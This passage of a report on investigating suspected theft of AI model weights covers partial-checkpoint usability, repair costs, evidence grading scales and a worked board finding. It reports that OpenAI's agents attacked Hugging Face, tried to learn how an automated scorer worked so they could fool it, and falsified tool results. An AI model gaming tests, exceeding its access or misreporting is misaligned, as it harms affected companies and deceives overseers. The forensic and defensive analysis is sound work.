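If the eight missing shards are scattered, eight layers have each lost about 29 percent of their contents, nearly all of it experts. That is 3.9 percent of the whole model, which is between the 1-in-32 and 1-in-16 losses that lowered DeepSeek V3's score by about half a point. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues spread the loss over every layer.

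The missing shards may also contain parts that every token uses, which take up about 0.3 GB per layer in this model. If those parts sit together in the files, the chance that a given missing shard includes some of them is about (5 + 0.3) ÷ 17, or 31 percent. Two or three of the eight missing shards probably would, and the thief would have to rebuild or skip those parts of the layers. Skipping two or three whole layers destroyed long reasoning in Qwen3-8B, but Gromov and colleagues found that larger models tolerate missing layers better.

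If the missing shards are consecutive, they hold a little more than two whole layers. Losing shards 199 to 206 would probably do the most damage, because the model would then lack its final layer and perhaps its output layer.

The developer shouldn't assume that 198 shards are useless without the other eight. It can remove the same eight from its own copy and test what remains, rather than rely on experiments with other models. The tests should include long reasoning, coding and the dangerous abilities that led the developer to guard the weights. The results show the minimum a thief could get from the model, because a thief may repair it. The developer should therefore test it again after some retraining and with last month's shards in place of the missing ones.

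The thief may also come back for the eight missing shards. A later attempt to read exactly those eight would be strong evidence that someone holds the other 198, so the developer should set an alert for it.

### Repair, training afresh or waiting

The cost of training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it is trained on. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 6,000 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used for their longest repairs. Those repairs restored scores on general-knowledge questions but not on math, and restoring long reasoning might take far more training. Repairing a damaged frontier model could therefore cost anywhere from a tiny fraction of the original training to most of it, and no published experiment narrows that range. Even an expensive repair would save the thief the work of designing the model and finding a training method that works.

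A thief can also wait for someone to publish a model that is just as good. Suppose the stolen model is nine months ahead of anything available for download. If the theft takes two months and repairing the partial checkpoint takes four, the thief has a three-month lead left. If the repair takes eight months, the thief has no lead, and downloading the public model would have been cheaper. A developer can estimate its lead by comparing its past models with later public ones.

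Some of the value lasts longer. An old checkpoint can fill gaps in a later theft from the same developer if the newer model descends from it. A model can also still help with something dangerous after better models come out, although it adds less once similar help is easy to get elsewhere.

### What a fragment reveals

A shard that nobody could run may still reveal how the developer designs its models. The names and dimensions in it can show the width of the layers, the number and size of the experts, and the precision of each part. High layer numbers indicate how deep the model is. Kimi-K2's figures are public because Moonshot published the model, but many companies keep theirs secret. The design might be worth more to a competitor than the incomplete weights, and a single unencrypted shard could contain much of it. The weights don't directly show what data the developer used or how it ran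 the training.

### Likely usability by missing part

| Missing part | Likely usability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer values | Runs normally; further training starts less smoothly | Known from practice |
| 3 to 6 percent of experts, evenly spread | Almost unchanged on short tests | Measured on one model; long tasks inferred |
| A quarter of experts, at random | Coding badly damaged or gone | Measured on four models |
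| Half of experts, chosen using the complete model | Coding nearly unchanged; tool use much worse | Measured, but a thief couldn't choose this way |
| A few critical experts | Repetitive output and little reasoning | Measured on two models |
| Two or three middle layers | Keeps most knowledge; long reasoning poor | Measured on small models; large ones inferred |
| Final layer | Badly damaged | Inferred from layer comparisons |
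| Embeddings | Doesn't run without a replacement | Inferred |
| Slices of every layer | Probably poor without retraining | Inferred |
| Configuration file | Usable after some delay | Inferred |
| Keys to encrypted shards | None while the keys stay safe | Inferred from how encryption works |
| Latest version of some layers, with older ones in their place | Nearly normal after more training | Measured for fine-tuning; a month's difference inferred |
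| Parts that a related model can supply | Probably good, if the two models are close | Inferred |
| 8 of 206 shards in the worked case | Possibly good on short tasks; uncertain on long ones | Inferred; the developer can measure it |

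## Combining the evidence and stating the finding

After investigators have read the logs and measured the traffic, a board or a government agency will ask them whether someone stole the weights. The evidence will be stronger for some parts of the answer than for others, and a yes or no would hide that, so it's safer to state six findings separately.

| Finding | Main evidence | Record that would overturn it |
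|---|---|---|
| Access: the intruder could open the files | Login records; permissions during the window | Proof that the account lacked read permission at the time |
| Reading: someone opened the shards | Storage logs; key-use logs | A scheduled job that accounts for the reads |
| Staging: someone prepared a copy | Disk-use history; leftover archives | A backup or engineering job that made the same files |
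| Departure: data crossed the boundary | Flow records; the provider's byte counts | Proof that the records counted internal traffic |
| Completeness: the whole checkpoint left | Shard-by-shard reads; transfer-tool logs | An entry showing that some shards failed to send |
| Identity: the data came from one particular checkpoint | Hashes, dates, permissions and sizes | A recovered file whose hash belongs to another checkpoint |

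A checkpoint can be stolen without being staged first, so the lack of a staged copy doesn't rule out theft. But a finding that the stolen copy was complete, or that it came from a particular checkpoint, depends on the finding that checkpoint data left. A conclusion that combines uncertain findings is less certain than any of them. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a transfer carried a checkpoint's shards and, if it did, a 50 percent chance that it carried all of them. The chance that a complete copy left is then 0.75 × 0.50, or about 38 percent.

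### Two scales for expressing certainty

Eoghan Casey's *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (2002) proposes a seven-level scale for grading the records behind a claim. The grade depends mainly on how hard the records are to tamper with and whether independent sources agree.

| Level | Casey's term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Incorrect | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | Highly questionable |
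| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | One source, unprotected against tampering |
| C3 | Possible | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or inconsistent |
| C4 | Probable | Protected against tampering, or unprotected but from several independent sources that agree |
| C5 | Almost certain | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as lost data |
| C6 | Certain | Tamper-proof and unquestionable |

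A command history from a machine the intruder controlled would rate C2 by itself. Matching traffic totals from a cloud provider and an internet carrier would rate C5, because the intruder probably couldn't alter either record.

US intelligence agencies grade the likelihood of the event instead. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, defines seven bands of likelihood: almost no chance (1 to 5 percent), very unlikely (5 to 20), unlikely (20 to 45), roughly even chance (45 to 55), likely or probable (55 to 80), very likely (80 to 95) and almost certain (95 to 99). Analysts separately rate their confidence, usually as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. To avoid confusion, the directive bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

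An investigator might therefore write: "An earlier theft is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because most of the logs have expired."

"Probable" means something different on each scale, so an investigator who uses the word should name the scale. Records that nobody could have falsified, for example, may still leave an even chance that a transfer was video.

### Four statements that readers confuse

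| Statement | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody took the weights | An upper bound below the size of anything worth taking, for every route and the whole window |
| The logs exclude a theft within stated limits | The same bound for named systems, routes and dates, with a list of what it leaves out |
| We found no evidence of a theft | A description of the search and of its chance of finding a theft |
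| We can't answer the question | A list of the missing records, and whether any might still turn up |

A company that barely looked can truthfully say it found no evidence, and readers may take this to mean that nothing happened. The search method matters as well as the number of logs searched. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, reports that a simple scan of the logs from the July 2026 attack recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the intruders' encryption key.

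### Hugging Face's disclosures and corrections

Hugging Face made three kinds of statement in one paragraph of its first disclosure, on July 16. It said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. It described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", which means it claimed to have ruled out tampering with them.

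The last claim was the easiest to check. According to noze, the published images and packages matched their expected hashes, so anyone with a trusted list of those hashes could repeat the comparison. To check the tampering claim, users could compare public models with copies they had downloaded earlier, but they couldn't see how Hugging Face had searched for tampering.

The July 27 report answered the customer question by identifying five datasets. It also covered an internal database that the agents had read, and two accounts state that finding with different strength. noze writes that network flow logs "rule out bulk extraction". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* limits the finding to the nodes that Hugging Face examined. The narrower wording is easier to defend, since data could have left through a node that nobody examined. Neither account defines "bulk" in bytes, which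 an investigator of a checkpoint theft would need.

Counts can also reassure readers too much. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against credential and key stores. The agents still opened one secret object, which contained 136 keys.

Hugging Face later corrected several details. The whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, but activity inside its own systems had lasted only about two and a half. On July 30, the company stopped describing the five datasets as answer keys and said instead that their names and files suggested a connection to the tests. noze's account still describes them as "holding solutions", so anyone who relied on it would repeat a claim that Hugging Face had withdrawn.

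*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes would be a failure only if the company had made them silently. The paper labels claims as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. An investigator could do the same and date each correction, so that readers can see what the developer knew when it made a decision.

Outsiders could check part of the account. Hugging Face's public replay of the attack covers 17,613 actions, and the daily counts that noze gives add up to that number. This shows that the account is consistent, but not that it is complete, and the replay leaves out or disguises hostnames and other identifying details. Swarm traces recovered attack code from public links, and the code matched Hugging Face's own findings. That was a better check, but a checkpoint thief might leave nothing in public.

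### Statements about model weights in October 2026

In October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours during a test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said they never reached model weights (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

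That denies any access to the weights, so it would also rule out that anyone read them or that they left. It can be simpler to prove than a claim about outbound data, because nobody has to measure traffic if the compromised systems had no network path to the weights and held no credentials for them. But Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached internal Slack messages, and employees sometimes paste passwords into chat, so the proof would have to include a search of those messages.

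Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral hadn't disclosed all of its testing. If so, Cathedral's account can't establish how far the intrusion went, and the denial depends on Anthropic's own logs. Outsiders could check very little, because neither company had named the affected vendors or vulnerabilities. An investigator would have an unusual advantage, because the intruder is known and could hand over its own records.

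OpenAI chose more cautious wording the same month, after the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The company said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to the technology site TechSpot. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. To judge how strongly OpenAI's statement counts against a theft, an outsider would need to know which systems and dates the company had searched. Theft by insiders is also generally harder to detect, because an employee's file access can look like routine work.

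### Common errors in combining evidence

Investigators tend to anchor on the first scope they set. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If OpenAI had investigated only whether its data was affected, it could have answered that question correctly and still missed the attacker. One precaution is to have someone outside the original team look for records that don't fit the current scope.

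Another error is to count one source twice. The blog breached.company describes four "independent accounts" of the July attack that support one another, but two of them share data. The four are OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's timeline, the review by METR and Redwood Research, and a disclosure by JFrog, whose software the agents exploited. The reviewers worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on their review in its own report, so anything missing from the transcripts could be missing from both accounts. Hugging Face's platform logs are a separate source, so their agreement with OpenAI's transcripts is much stronger evidence than agreement between OpenAI's report and the review.

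Investigators or their readers can also mistake a bound for an estimate. In the worked case, the 648 TB limit is the private circuit's capacity, not an estimate of how much an intruder sent, so averaging zero and 648 TB would be meaningless. Treating a lower bound as an estimate can understate how much was taken, as could have happened with the British Library's 440 GB figure.

### What outside reviewers can and can't settle

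The METR and Redwood Research review is the most detailed recent example of outsiders examining an AI developer's incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the period to review, June 26 to July 13, and the reviewers concentrated on its last week.

The review corrected and added to what outsiders knew. Hugging Face had believed that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. The transcripts showed that they could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The reviewers also found the falsified tool results that OpenAI's own account omitted. When they reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

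The review's terms still left large gaps. OpenAI says its models also attacked the company's internal research infrastructure, but the review covered neither the later compromise of that infrastructure nor OpenAI's investigation process. It therefore provides no evidence on whether the agents reached model weights there. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it, so their review isn't an audit of that report.

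OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers, but they stand by their conclusions.

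A review of a suspected weight theft would need broader terms. The reviewers should be able to extend the period they examine, because investigators often find that an intrusion began earlier than they first thought. They should get traffic records directly from the cloud provider and the carrier, since a developer can hand over only the records it has and knows about. They could also run their own test transfers without warning the search team. The developer could withhold hostnames and keys from the published version and still disclose which systems, routes and dates the logs covered.

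### The finding in the worked case

The developer could state its finding as follows.

1. **Reading: confirmed.** One service role read 198 of the 206 shards of the October 2 checkpoint in full, or 990 GB. The storage access log lists the reads, and the provider's usage report is consistent with them.
2. **Departure of a matching volume: confirmed.** A machine sent 1.10 TB to one unfamiliar address over 9 days, which is about 1.06 TB after subtracting packet headers. Flow records and the provider's bill agree.
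3. **The volume being those shards: probable (55 to 80 percent).** The sizes match, and responders found a deleted folder with the checkpoint's name on the sending machine. But nobody has recovered a file from the receiving end or tied the address to the intruder, and the transfer was about 70 GB larger than the 198 shards.
4. **A complete copy: undetermined.** No log shows a read of the other eight shards. The transfer was large enough to include them, and the intruder could have taken them from an inference server's disk.
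5. **An earlier theft: cannot be excluded.** The stolen login existed from January 4, and usable logs cover only the last 90 of the 240 days before September. Nobody ever logged the private circuit.

The first finding names the role rather than the intruder, because the reads don't show who was using the role. The evidence for this finding rates C4 on Casey's scale because the access log isn't protected against tampering but an independent record supports it. The evidence for the transfer rates C5 if the intruder couldn't alter the flow records. The deleted folder rates only C2, because it comes from a machine the intruder may have controlled.

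The third finding is only probable, even though the clues favored the October 2 checkpoint over last month's by 180 to 1, because those odds apply only if the transfer carried one of the two. A recovered shard with a matching hash would confirm that the transfer carried weights from the October 2 version. If a partner confirmed receiving a terabyte of video at that address, the third finding would no longer hold, but the first two would.

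For last month's checkpoint, the developer can use the storage log to rule out a full download from the main object store between September 3 and October 30, provided the log is complete for those dates. This finding doesn't cover copies on inference servers.

A one-sentence finding for the board could read, "Someone probably copied out most or all of the October 2 checkpoint, and we can't rule out an earlier theft."

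### Whether to assume theft when records are missing

US health privacy rules already have a presumption of this kind. When someone uses or discloses patient data without permission, the organization must treat the event as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. A similar rule for model weights would stop a developer from benefiting from its own poor logging and encourage it to keep better records. It would also counter the temptation to treat gaps in the evidence as a sign that nothing was stolen.

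The cost of being wrong also favors caution. If a precaution costs C and would prevent harm H after a theft, it's worth taking when:

probability of theft > C ÷ H

In the worked case, finding nothing in the 90 days of logs lowered the probability of an earlier theft from 30 to 22 percent. At 22 percent, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 4.5 times its cost. Replacing an encryption key that opens old copies would easily meet that threshold if the model is dangerous.

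But a developer with 90 days of logs would have to presume theft after every intrusion that lasted longer than that, and the presumption would then depend more on how long it keeps logs than on what the intruder did. A false report of theft can also do harm. A government might blame another country for it, or a rival might cut safety testing because it believes a competitor now has the model. Developers might also become less willing to admit that their logs have gaps.

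These objections apply much more to announcing a theft as fact than to taking precautions. The developer can record that a theft "cannot be excluded" and still replace the keys, set an alert for reads of the eight missing shards and watch for a model that behaves like its own. More serious steps, such as telling other governments that someone else has the model, require stronger evidence than a gap in the logs.
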